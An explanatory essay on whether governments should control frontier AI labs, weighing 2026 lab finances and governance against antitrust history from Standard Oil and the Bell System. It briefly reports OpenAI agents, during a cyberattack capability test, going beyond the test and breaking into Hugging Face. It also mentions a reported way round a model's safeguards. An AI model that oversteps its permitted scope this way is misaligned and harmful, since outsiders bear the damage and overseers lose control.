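# Should the state control frontier AI? Standard Oil, the railways, the atomic bomb and other precedents

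## What state control of AI would mean and why people ask for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, these systems write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford to train them. People in the field call these companies labs. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has its own private and partly private labs. State control of AI means any arrangement in which a government decides how labs build, release or use frontier systems, whether or not it owns the labs. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, is the most drastic form.

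The labs have grown very quickly. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, and ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), it told investors that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies a little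 under 1.2 billion weekly users.

These companies are less financially secure than their valuations suggest. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's losses are much smaller, but it has promised to buy a large amount of computing power. Observers' estimates of that commitment range from $500 billion to $900 billion, the higher figure coming from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A government that took over a lab would presumably have to honour those contracts or find a way out of them.

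### The argument for public control

The people who want more public control do not have much else in common. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to take it from its "oligarchs". When readers took him to be proposing a rescue of the companies, he answered with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big labs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants his company to stay private and wants Congress to let the government block dangerous models. Still, most of them draw on some version of one argument:

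1. A few firms will hold a capability that economies and armies depend on. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
2. Nobody elected the people who own and run those firms. (A fact, which matters only given the moral claim that power on this scale should answer to the public.)
3. Competition makes the firms take risks that other people bear. (Empirical as to the cause; moral in the claim that it is wrong to impose such risks on people who never agreed to them.)
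4. Only the state has the authority and the means to correct this. (Moral and legal as to authority, empirical as to means.)

The case for state control of frontier AI rests on moral claims, a forecast about AI and an assumption that the government is competent to control it. Someone can accept the moral claims entirely and still reject the conclusion because they doubt the forecast or the government's competence. In practice, much of the disagreement seems to come from these doubts.

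One reason people ask for state control is dependence on AI companies. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026. That shows wide use, but dependence also requires that switching be hard, and OpenAI's recent price cuts suggest that customers have some choice. Railway regulators long faced a similar question about whether their industry tended towards a single supplier. The military evidence is more striking. *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the American and Israeli strike on Iran. It adds that Palantir, a large supplier of software to the American military, would have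 to rebuild its main AI platform in the middle of its contracts if it lost access to Claude.

It is hard to dispute that unelected owners hold much of the control over Anthropic. Its seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, but a majority vote among them directs a special share with 50.1% of the voting power on key matters, according to Daily Sabah. An independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic says it needs to concentrate control in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI. Advocates of nationalisation could make nearly the same argument for giving control to the state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders run the company more or less indefinitely, and as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

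The moral implications are less clear. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with elected government over "unelected private companies" and said he was terrified of companies that "act like they have more power than the government". In the same exchange, he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because the Constitution forbids it. So he too would have the company refuse in at least one case. An election gives a government a claim to decide how AI is used, but it does not make every use legitimate, and a private lab that can refuse may be one of the few checks on a bad use.

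### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest example of risk to outsiders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that act on computers by themselves, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI designed the test or how well it isolated the agents. Economists would call this an externality, because OpenAI stood to gain from the test while Hugging Face bore part of the harm from its failure.

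The breach is much weaker evidence that competition was to blame. A hurried or careless government laboratory could have run the same test with the same poor containment. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman was reluctant to draw a general lesson from this one incident and pointed instead to the speed of progress.

The labs' statements about their own incentives are better evidence about competition. Anthropic warned investors that using AI to speed up its research may cause its models to improve faster than its safety work. Mowshowitz also takes the listing documents to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down alone, and that it regards the rest as something the whole industry must do. This is a collective action problem, because each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but loses ground if it does so by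 itself. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that the only way to get universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". Labs can still resist the pressure to some extent, as the same article reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks without any law requiring it.

### Can the state do it?

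The claim that only the state can correct the problem looks like the weakest of the four, at least in practice. The argument about authority is fairly solid, because companies can make promises and industries can sign accords, but only a law binds a lab that would rather not take part. The argument is weaker on the state's ability to act, where the American record so far is poor. Altman expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he first testified in 2023, and he told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that it never came. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first public call to slow the industry down, Congress had still passed nothing.

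Another worry, besides slowness, is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, used that term to dismiss Amodei's November proposals. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments, but the many companies with small custom models cannot. The usual reply is that small models can be dangerous too, especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That is a reason for some regulation of small models, but it does not really address Sacks's point about cost. Adam Thierer goes further in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treating the present demands as the latest round of a call that follows every major technological revolution.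 He may be right about the pattern, but the earlier demands were not necessarily wrong, which is a reason to look at the older cases one by one.

A third worry, specific to ownership, is that the state might lose a company's capability by taking it over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where the government has far more power over private firms than Washington does. A nationalised lab that lost its best researchers, or that answered mostly to a bureaucracy, could fall behind however much computing power the state gave it.

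### Four aims

"Control" also covers several purposes that people often treat as one. Thierer lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing as the usual justifications. A slightly different division works better for comparison with past cases: fair markets, public authority over major decisions, containment of danger, and a public share of the gains.

People who want fair markets worry that a lab will overcharge customers, shut out rivals or favour its own products. Competition law and rules on prices and access address those problems but don't make models safe. Public authority means that the state decides matters such as whether a model may go on sale or whether the army may use it for surveillance. That requires a legal power to approve or refuse, through licensing or a golden share, which is a holding of any size that carries a veto over named decisions. To contain danger,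 the state needs inspectors, security standards and the ability to stop a training run, and it needs them at every lab capable of causing the harm. Taxes or state shareholdings can give the public a share of the gains without changing how the labs operate.

The remedies can also conflict. Strict safety licensing may protect the largest labs from competitors, which is Sacks's complaint. Splitting a lab in two might lower prices but leave two companies racing instead of one. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state which profits from owning shares in a lab may become less willing to investigate it or hold it liable. He proposes putting any stake in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights. This seems a sensible way to share the gains, but it deliberately gives up the public authority that many supporters of state shareholding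 want. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* also separates profit-sharing from public control, with non-voting shares to distribute profits and golden shares for threats to public safety.

The question "should the state control AI?" is too coarse, because a person could consistently want the government to block dangerous models but not to own shares in AI companies, or the reverse.

### Degrees of control

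The available measures form a rough scale, from those that leave a lab's management almost untouched to those that replace it.

1. Reporting. Labs must tell the government what they are training and what their safety tests found. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required this under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The government learns more and the lab still decides.
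2. Licensing. A lab needs permission before it trains or releases certain models. An executive order of June 2026 rejected this for the United States. It created a voluntary route by which labs can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. Amodei's November proposals, with a government power to block training or release, would amount to licensing or something close to it.
3. Priority orders. The government requires a company to fill public orders before private ones, for instance by reserving computing capacity for the armed forces. This settles who gets served first, and the product may be as dangerous as before.
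4. Utility regulation. A public body controls the company's prices, its duty to serve and its treatment of customers, as it might for an electricity supplier.
5. Equity stakes. The state owns part of the company's shares, with or without votes.
6. Public laboratories. The state trains models of its own, with its own staff and computers, next to the private labs or in competition with them.
7. Full ownership. The state takes over the labs themselves, perhaps merging them into a single project.

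The list ranks options by how far the state moves towards owning and running the technology, not by how much power it gains over any given decision. A 5% stake without votes is above licensing on the list but gives the government much less say over whether a model is released. Even an enormous public laboratory could leave OpenAI free to do as it likes.

A breakup, in which a court or agency divides one company into several private ones, does not fit on the scale. The state often uses its power very forcefully in a breakup, but the company's power goes to other private owners, not to the state. A breakup therefore suits people who object to a firm's size, but it offers little to those who object to private decisions about dangerous technology, since more private owners would be making them.

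### The warnings of March 2026 and soft nationalisation

Talk of nationalising the labs reached a wide audience in early March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, spoke at a Washington summit hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Using a slur, he said that an industry that promises to take everyone's white-collar job and also defies the military should expect the government to nationalise its technology. Gioino reports that Karp fears a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should take over the technology industry.

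Musk replied "Good point" on social media, Futurism reported. He may have been endorsing the prediction, or only the rebuke to his competitors. Altman said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

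None of the three was campaigning for nationalisation. Karp was warning against it, and he had an interest because Palantir both sells to the military and relies on the labs' models. By June, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026), he expected Sanders's demand for half of the companies to look moderate within two years. The remarks are decent evidence that people at the top of the industry took the possibility of nationalisation seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be a good idea.

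Two years earlier, Cheng and Katzke had argued that soft nationalisation, their term for growing government control over companies that stay in private hands, was more likely than Washington gathering the labs into a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This was a prediction, not a recommendation. They reasoned that the American government is committed to military and technological superiority, and will want more say over the labs as AI comes to matter more for that. Outright ownership, they argued, would be very expensive and legally difficult, partly because some labs are integrated into parent companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and it might destroy the competition that put American AI in front. The government also has many lesser tools, including inspections, security clearances, limits on customers, control of computing power and seats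 on boards. Cheng and Katzke expected it to combine these as the need arose, and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

So far the prediction has held up fairly well. The Cairo Review describes soft nationalisation as already under way in 2026 and calls full nationalisation a crisis option. Its main example is Fable 5, an Anthropic model to which the government temporarily restricted access after learning of a possible way round its safeguards. Officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies appear to have improvised the decision between them, with no settled rule on who had the authority to make it. It names four developments that could push Washington further:

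- a model with alarming abilities in areas such as cyberattack or biology;
- a major advance that the government learns about too late;
- heavy military dependence on the models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The thesis has two weaknesses. First, "soft nationalisation" is a loose term. If it covers a reporting duty, then banks and drug companies have been softly nationalised for decades, and almost any future short of total inaction or total seizure would confirm the prediction. Second, Cheng and Katzke expected national security to be the main reason for state control and economic stability a smaller one, but the push for public shareholding in 2026 has had largely different motives. Sanders and President Trump both present it as a way for ordinary Americans to share in the wealth, and Kalash suggests that the companies might accept a small public stake as political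 insurance.

Both sides of the dispute reach for history, and a famous name such as Standard Oil or the Manhattan Project can lend weight to an argument that the facts of the case would not bear out. Four questions help to tell whether a precedent is any use:

1. What problem did the state set out to solve, and which of the four aims did it serve?
2. What did the state actually do, and under what legal power?
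3. What followed, including the effects that nobody intended?
4. Does the comparison hold for frontier AI, given who owns it, how easily others can copy it and how fast it changes?

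## Standard Oil and the Bell System: what breaking up a monopoly did

John D. Rockefeller's oil-refining company, Standard Oil, started in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870 with a small share of an overcrowded business. By the end of the decade it controlled about nine-tenths of American refining. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dividing it into 34 companies. AT&T ran most American telephones through a family of companies called the Bell System. The Bell System settled one antitrust case in 1956, and the settlement of another split it up in 1984. In each case the government's main aim was a fair market. Standard Oil is the more famous precedent, but economists have measured the effects of the Bell remedies much better.

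### How Standard Oil took over refining

Refiners in the 1860s mostly made kerosene for lamps. A small refinery was cheap to build, and far too many people built one. Tarbell (1904), a journalist who did much to turn the public against Standard Oil, counted three barrels of refining capacity for every barrel of crude oil produced. Her book, *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, also reports that Rockefeller's export price fell from 58¾ cents a gallon in 1865 to 26⅜ cents in 1870. Better equipment favoured refineries with around $500,000 of capital, and Rockefeller merged several small firms early to reach that size. Montague (1904), in *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company*, a more sympathetic account, attributes the company's position in 1870 to efficiency alone. Its share of national output was still modest that year, at 4% according to Montague and 10% according to testimony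 cited by McGee (1958) in *Predatory Price Cutting*.

The next stage depended on the railways. A railway published an open rate for carrying oil, then privately returned part of it to favoured shippers as a rebate. Standard received rebates, but so did other firms. When a rival Cleveland refiner complained in 1868 or 1869, the railway's agent gave him one too, 15 cents a barrel off an open rate of 40 cents. Large shippers did best, and could play three competing railways (the Pennsylvania, the Erie and the New York Central) against each other. The railways met every year to fix freight rates, then broke their own agreements to win traffic.

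In the winter of 1871–72 the railways and a group of refiners drew up a plan to stop this. The refiners organised as the South Improvement Company, in which Rockefeller and his associates held 900 of the 2,000 shares. They would divide their oil among the railways in fixed proportions, 45% to the Pennsylvania and the rest equally to the other two. In return they would get rebates on their own oil and also "drawbacks", which were payments from the railway on every barrel that a competitor shipped. Tarbell's figures for a Cleveland refiner, in cents per barrel, show how much was at stake:

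| Journey | Independent refiner pays | Part of that payment passed to the combination | Member of the combination pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, Oil Regions to Cleveland | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Refined oil, Cleveland to New York | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Both journeys | 280 | 90 | 190 |

The independent refiner would pay 90 cents a barrel more than a member for the same two journeys (leaving aside the oil lost in refining), and the railways would pass another 90 cents of his payment to his competitors. If the combination and the independents shipped equal amounts, these drawbacks would cut the combination's net freight cost to 100 cents a barrel, against 280 for everyone else. An independent could not close that gap by running a better refinery. The contracts also required the railways to send the combination daily records of everyone's shipments, so that it would know who its rivals were selling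 to and how much.

The plan leaked before it took effect. On 22 February 1872 one Cleveland shipper's rate on crude jumped without notice from 35 to 65 cents, according to The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*, a later chapter of Tarbell's history. Oil producers held mass meetings and refused to sell to the combination. The railways cancelled the contracts on 25 March, before the combination had shipped any oil under them, and Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter in April.

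Yet in 1871 and 1872 Standard bought nearly all of the 35 to 40 refineries in Cleveland. The company later argued that a contract that never took effect could not have driven anyone out, and that some of the purchases came before the signing. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, finds this defense weak, because the parties had settled the terms by late 1871 and Rockefeller himself cited the coming rates when urging rivals to sell. The threat of those rates seems to have been enough to make them sell.

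Standard kept buying refineries for decades, acquiring 123 in all and dismantling at least 75. It usually paid the owners partly in its own shares, and many stayed on as managers. From 1874 it also bought pipelines, which carried crude from the wells to the railways. That September the railways raised their oil rates nearly to the level of the abandoned contracts. But they allowed a rebate of 22 cents on oil from five pipeline systems, including Standard's, that kept to an agreed tariff. Small pipelines outside the agreement sold out or joined a larger system. In 1877 the Pennsylvania Railroad backed a rival pipeline and refining business, carried its oil at a loss, and gave up after several months. By 1879 Standard and its allied firms refined 90 to 95% of the country's oil.

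Standard created the trust last, as a legal device for managing what it had already won. According to LexPlug's case brief, the shareholders of about 40 companies gave their shares to nine trustees in 1882 in exchange for certificates entitling them to part of the earnings. The trustees ran the companies together. Ohio's supreme court declared the trust illegal in 1892. The owners rebuilt it in 1899 as a holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which owned the shares of the other companies.

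### Was it just a better company?

Defenders of Standard Oil point to the price of kerosene, which fell from about 30 cents a gallon in 1870 to around 6 cents two decades later, according to Bowdoin College, which attributes the fall to economies of scale. Consumers gained from cheap kerosene, but it is hard to say how much the monopoly contributed. The export price had already more than halved in the five years before 1870, while dozens of refiners were competing, and it fell faster then than under Standard.

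The rebates also had some justification, since a large customer who saves a supplier money can reasonably expect a discount. The Lake Shore Railroad said that sixty carloads of oil a day would let it run whole trains of oil cars and cut the round trip from Cleveland to New York from thirty days to ten, so it would need only a third of the investment in cars. Standard also took over loading and the risk of fire.

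Crane accepts that these savings explain part of the rebates. But nobody has shown that the discounts were in proportion to the savings, and Standard's own lawyers did not base their defence on that argument. The drawbacks are even harder to explain as payment for a service. Under one arrangement with the New York Central, Standard received 18 cents a barrel for storing its rivals' oil, plus 10% of the freight charge. The 18 cents sounds like an ordinary warehouse fee, but the percentage looks more like a tax on competitors, because it bore little relation to how much they used the warehouse.

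### The Sherman Act and the ruling of 1911

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Section 1 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and Section 2 forbids monopolising a market or trying to. The Act lets the federal government ask a court to stop the offence. The government has to prove its case before a judge can break up a company.

On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that Standard had violated both sections of the Sherman Act. It also adopted the "rule of reason", under which the Act condemns only unreasonable restraints of trade. Size alone was not an offence. The justices inferred from the company's long series of combinations and its treatment of rivals that its owners had meant to exclude others from the business. Courts still decide monopolisation cases using some version of this distinction between winning a market and shutting others out of it.

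The breakup required Standard Oil's holding company to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so the same people owned all 34 companies the day after. Many of these companies had separate territories and little immediate reason to compete in each other's. Rockefeller held about a quarter of the shares. Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize* (1991) reports that most of the successors' shares doubled in value within a year, and Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) reports that Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* adds that several of the successors soon recombined, and concludes that the breakup changed the legal form of the monopoly more than the concentration of wealth behind it.

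The share prices are ambiguous evidence, though. Demand for petrol was growing fast as Americans bought cars, and investors could see the accounts of the separate companies for the first time. Share prices might well have risen without a breakup.

It is also unclear how much the breakup helped competition, because Standard had already been losing market share for years. A company executive put its share of refining at about 75% in 1888, and historians usually estimate around 65% by 1911. Its share of crude production fell from 33% in 1898 to 11% in 1906 as drillers opened new fields and companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew there. Crandall (2016) reviewed nine major cases in which courts or agencies restructured a company and, except for the 1984 breakup of AT&T, found very little evidence that such remedies increased competition, raised output or lowered prices.

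### Did Standard Oil sell below cost?

Much of Standard Oil's reputation comes from predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until competitors close and then raising prices to recover the losses. The government alleged that Standard had done this in more than a hundred local markets. Tarbell collected letters from dealers that seem to support the charge. In one, Standard's agents warned dealers in South Bend, Washington, that any further carload of a rival's oil would have to sell at half its cost.

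McGee argued in 1958 that the story was false, and began with the logic. To force the price down in a market, Standard had to supply the customers who came for the low price. With 75% of sales and the same costs as everybody else, it would lose three times as much as all its rivals together, for example $30,000 to their $10,000. The rivals could shut their plants for a few months and leave Standard to carry the losses. If they went bankrupt, somebody else could buy the refineries cheaply and reopen them once prices recovered. Buying a rival outright avoids these problems. Suppose a refinery is worth $50,000 to its owner under competition and $80,000 to a monopolist. At a price of $60,000, both buyer and seller gain, and the monopoly profits begin at once.

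He then went through the trial record of more than 11,000 pages and found no case in which Standard used predatory prices to force out a rival refiner or buy its plant for less. In *Matsushita* (1986), a case about Japanese television makers, the Supreme Court cited his article among the evidence that firms rarely try predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed. Lower courts have dismissed most predatory pricing claims since.

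Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee proved much less than this. McGee never compared Standard's costs with its prices, which he needed to do to show that it did not sell below cost. Some of his individual judgements are also hasty. When a former employee testified that a price war had forced a dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the denial as settling the matter. In Augusta, Georgia, he emphasised a witness's statement that Standard cut prices only "as a last resort", even though this confirms that the company did cut them.

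Leslie also overreaches when he says that the 1911 Court held Standard guilty of predatory pricing, because the words he quotes come from the part of the opinion that lists the government's charges. McGee's logic has a gap as well, since he considers each purchase separately. A company that means to buy a hundred refineries might gain from one well-publicised price war if it persuades the other ninety-nine owners to accept less. McGee did suggest testing for this by looking at the prices Standard paid where people accused it of predation.

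Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, trace Standard's monopoly to transport rather than refining. Refineries were easy to build and railways were hard to build, so a lasting monopoly was more likely to come from the railways. The three railway companies wanted to act as a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices up, but each gained by secretly undercutting the others. Standard shipped so much oil that it could make undercutting pointless by moving cargoes between lines until each railway had its agreed share. In return, the railways charged Standard's competitors more, which helped Standard buy them and kept new refiners out. Granitz and Klein also find that Standard's power over prices disappeared whenever the railway cartel broke down.

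Their account and McGee's can both be largely right, because McGee explains why Standard preferred to buy its rivals, while Granitz and Klein explain why so many agreed to sell. In *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, Priest (2012) calls the railway theory dominant but thinks it needs re-examination. In *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, Klein (2012) says nearly everyone now accepts that favourable railway rates were crucial in the 1870s.

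If so, the breakup came very late. The most useful step would probably have been to ban secret and unequal freight rates in 1872. Federal law generally did not penalise shippers for accepting such rates until Congress passed the Elkins Act in 1903.

### The Bell System: better evidence

AT&T owned local telephone companies across most of the country, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor. Apart from a year under federal control starting in 1918, it operated as a private, regulated monopoly. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, because a telephone network that buys from its own factory leaves little of the market to other manufacturers.

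The 1956 settlement left AT&T intact. The company agreed to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and to license all its existing patents to American companies without charge. It held 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of American patents then in force. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied the result in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Then they compared how often later patents by other firms cited each group. A citation usually means that the new invention builds on the old one.

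Citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% in the first five years relative to the matched group. The increase came from outside telecommunications, much of it from young and small companies. The economists found no effect within telecommunications. A manufacturer could now use Bell's inventions to make better telephone equipment, but the main customer, Bell, still owned its own equipment maker, Western Electric.

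The 1984 breakup targeted that remaining power. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept long distance, manufacturing and Bell Labs. Other long-distance companies had needed AT&T's local networks to reach their customers, while AT&T competed with them for the same business. The new local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates from patent records that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the breakup, and that firms with no connection to Bell drove the increase.

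The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and fibre optics and digital switching spread in the same years. Still, the two Bell cases suggest that opening the monopolist's technology to others helped in markets where the monopolist could not block the companies using it. Where the monopolist could block them, it helped to separate the network from the businesses that depended on it.

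An AI equivalent of the 1956 decree would order a lab to license its models or training methods to any applicant. That might greatly help competition and new products. It would also spread the same capabilities much more widely, which is what people who want to contain dangerous models are trying to prevent.

### From Standard Oil to OpenAI

Senator Bernie Sanders said in October 2025, when asked, that the government should break up OpenAI, but he added that the issue went deeper, according to Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up*. His worries included lost jobs, AI companions, weaker communication skills and a superintelligence that escapes human control. A breakup does not obviously help with any of these, since OpenAI's successors could still automate the same jobs and sell companions. OpenAI replied that it was a newcomer in a field shaped by much larger technology companies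 and that it had grown because people found its products useful.

The legal case for breaking up OpenAI would be difficult. Under the 1911 ruling, the government would have to prove both monopoly power and conduct that unfairly excluded rivals. OpenAI has several serious competitors, including open-weight models not very far behind, and Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also grew mostly by building its own products, whereas Standard bought more than a hundred refineries that a court could in principle separate again.

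It isn't clear what the parts of OpenAI would be, either. A judge could split ChatGPT from the business of selling models to other companies, or separate research from data centres. A trained model is much easier to divide than a refinery because each successor could have a complete copy, but the researchers and computing capacity would be harder to divide.

Third Bit describes venture-funded platforms as competing through something like predatory pricing, selling below cost for years to win a market and exploiting it afterwards. OpenAI's heavy losses are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they include the cost of training the next model, and customers may still pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* notes that a predator also has to recover its losses later without attracting new competitors. OpenAI seems unlikely to manage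 that soon, because there are many other well-funded labs and customers can change supplier. It might become possible if most of the other labs ran out of money first.

David Sacks used the comparison for a different purpose in May 2026, when he spoke of "Safe Oil". He had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The phrase fits his complaint that safety rules would favour the largest labs. That worry is reasonable, but Standard Oil is a poor example of it. Rockefeller won his market through purchases and private railway contracts, not safety rules, and stricter public rules on freight rates would have hindered him.

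### Do cloud and chip deals play the part of the rebate?

Labs depend on computing power somewhat as refiners depended on railways. Few companies can supply enough of it to train frontier models, and some of those companies have invested in the labs they supply. Federal Trade Commission staff examined three of these relationships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025): Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

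The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired shares or rights to revenue, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff named three possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled people, the partnered labs might find it harder to change supplier, and the cloud companies might see sensitive technical and commercial information that others could not. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

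The point about information most closely matches 1872, when the railways agreed to hand over records of every competitor's shipments. Google, for instance, sells computing power to Anthropic while building rival models. Preferential supply is another possible match. If chips are scarce and a supplier first serves the labs it has invested in, a lab without such an investor may fall behind even if its research is good. Chip makers have also joined these arrangements. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, running on Nvidia chips.

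Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks these fears are mostly misplaced. He sees the partnerships as a sensible division of labour, in which cloud companies provide money and computers and labs provide research skill. In his view, labs usually deal with several cloud companies, so no single supplier can hold them back, and the investments have helped new firms challenge the old ones. He also points out that leaders in digital markets often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone.

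Barnett seems right about the general pattern. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was buying capacity from Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft. There is no public evidence of anything like a drawback, in which one lab collects money whenever a rival buys computing power. The drawback was what made the 1872 contracts so hard to defend as ordinary discounts. The balance of power also differs, because the railways needed Standard to keep their cartel together and nobody has shown that the cloud companies need a lab for that purpose.

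His advice to wait for evidence of harm is less convincing. Most of Cleveland's independent refiners sold their businesses within a few months because of contracts that never took effect. By the time a regulator could have measured the damage, there were few competitors left to protect. A less drastic precaution than a breakup would be to require the partners to disclose discounts, supply priorities and exclusivity terms to the antitrust agencies. If the price a lab pays depends on how the supplier treats the lab's rivals, that would be a good reason to intervene.

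### Ownership, and a race the labs want to slow

The government never nationalised Standard Oil. It took no shares in the successor companies, set no prices for them and appointed nobody to their boards. Advocates of public ownership of AI companies can cite the anger at Rockefeller, but the state only moved his property from one set of private companies to another. The breakup also failed to share out his wealth, since he ended up richer. The case supports using antitrust law against a firm that excludes its competitors. It supports public ownership only weakly, by showing that one alternative left private fortunes intact.

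The danger of a race is a more serious objection to breaking up the labs. After the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in capability, and Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft soon backed him, according to a column in Townhall by Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute. Splitting one lab in two would add another party that has to agree to slow down. The increase in innovation after the Bell breakup benefited telephone users, but people worried about the speed of AI development might consider a similar increase harmful.

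Breakups would not necessarily speed up AI progress, though. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power in one place, so two half-sized OpenAIs might each progress more slowly than the original. They might also team up with other companies or cut safety work to compensate. The Bell evidence doesn't settle this, because most of the new telephone inventions did not need AT&T's full resources.

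Antitrust law also hinders the labs' preferred solution. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train a model above a certain size for six months, competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Section 1 of the Sherman Act exists to stop that kind of arrangement, however good the companies' motives. The companies have therefore asked for some antitrust protection while they coordinate on safety. Thayer calls the request "dubious" and argues that the White House accord of September 2026, in which each lab promised to admit outside evaluators, should end it. But the accord is voluntary, and admitting evaluators is not an agreement on the pace of development, so most of the original problem remains.

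The objection to an exemption is that it would license a cartel. Labs that are allowed to agree to delay their models might also delay price cuts, or set safety conditions that a newcomer cannot meet. Montague writes that the railways divided up traffic "in perfect good faith" to protect themselves from ruinous competition, and he regards the practice as normal for its time. The same arrangement helped one refiner eliminate nearly all the others. Catching labs that break an AI pact would also require somebody to see each lab's training plans. If the labs can see one another's plans, they have much of what they would need to run a cartel.

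An antitrust exemption could be much narrower than the labs might like. It could cover only specified risks and training limits, expire unless Congress renewed it, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Independent evaluators could report violations to the government without passing one lab's information to another. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a similar defence against antitrust claims when they follow voluntary agreements under government supervision.

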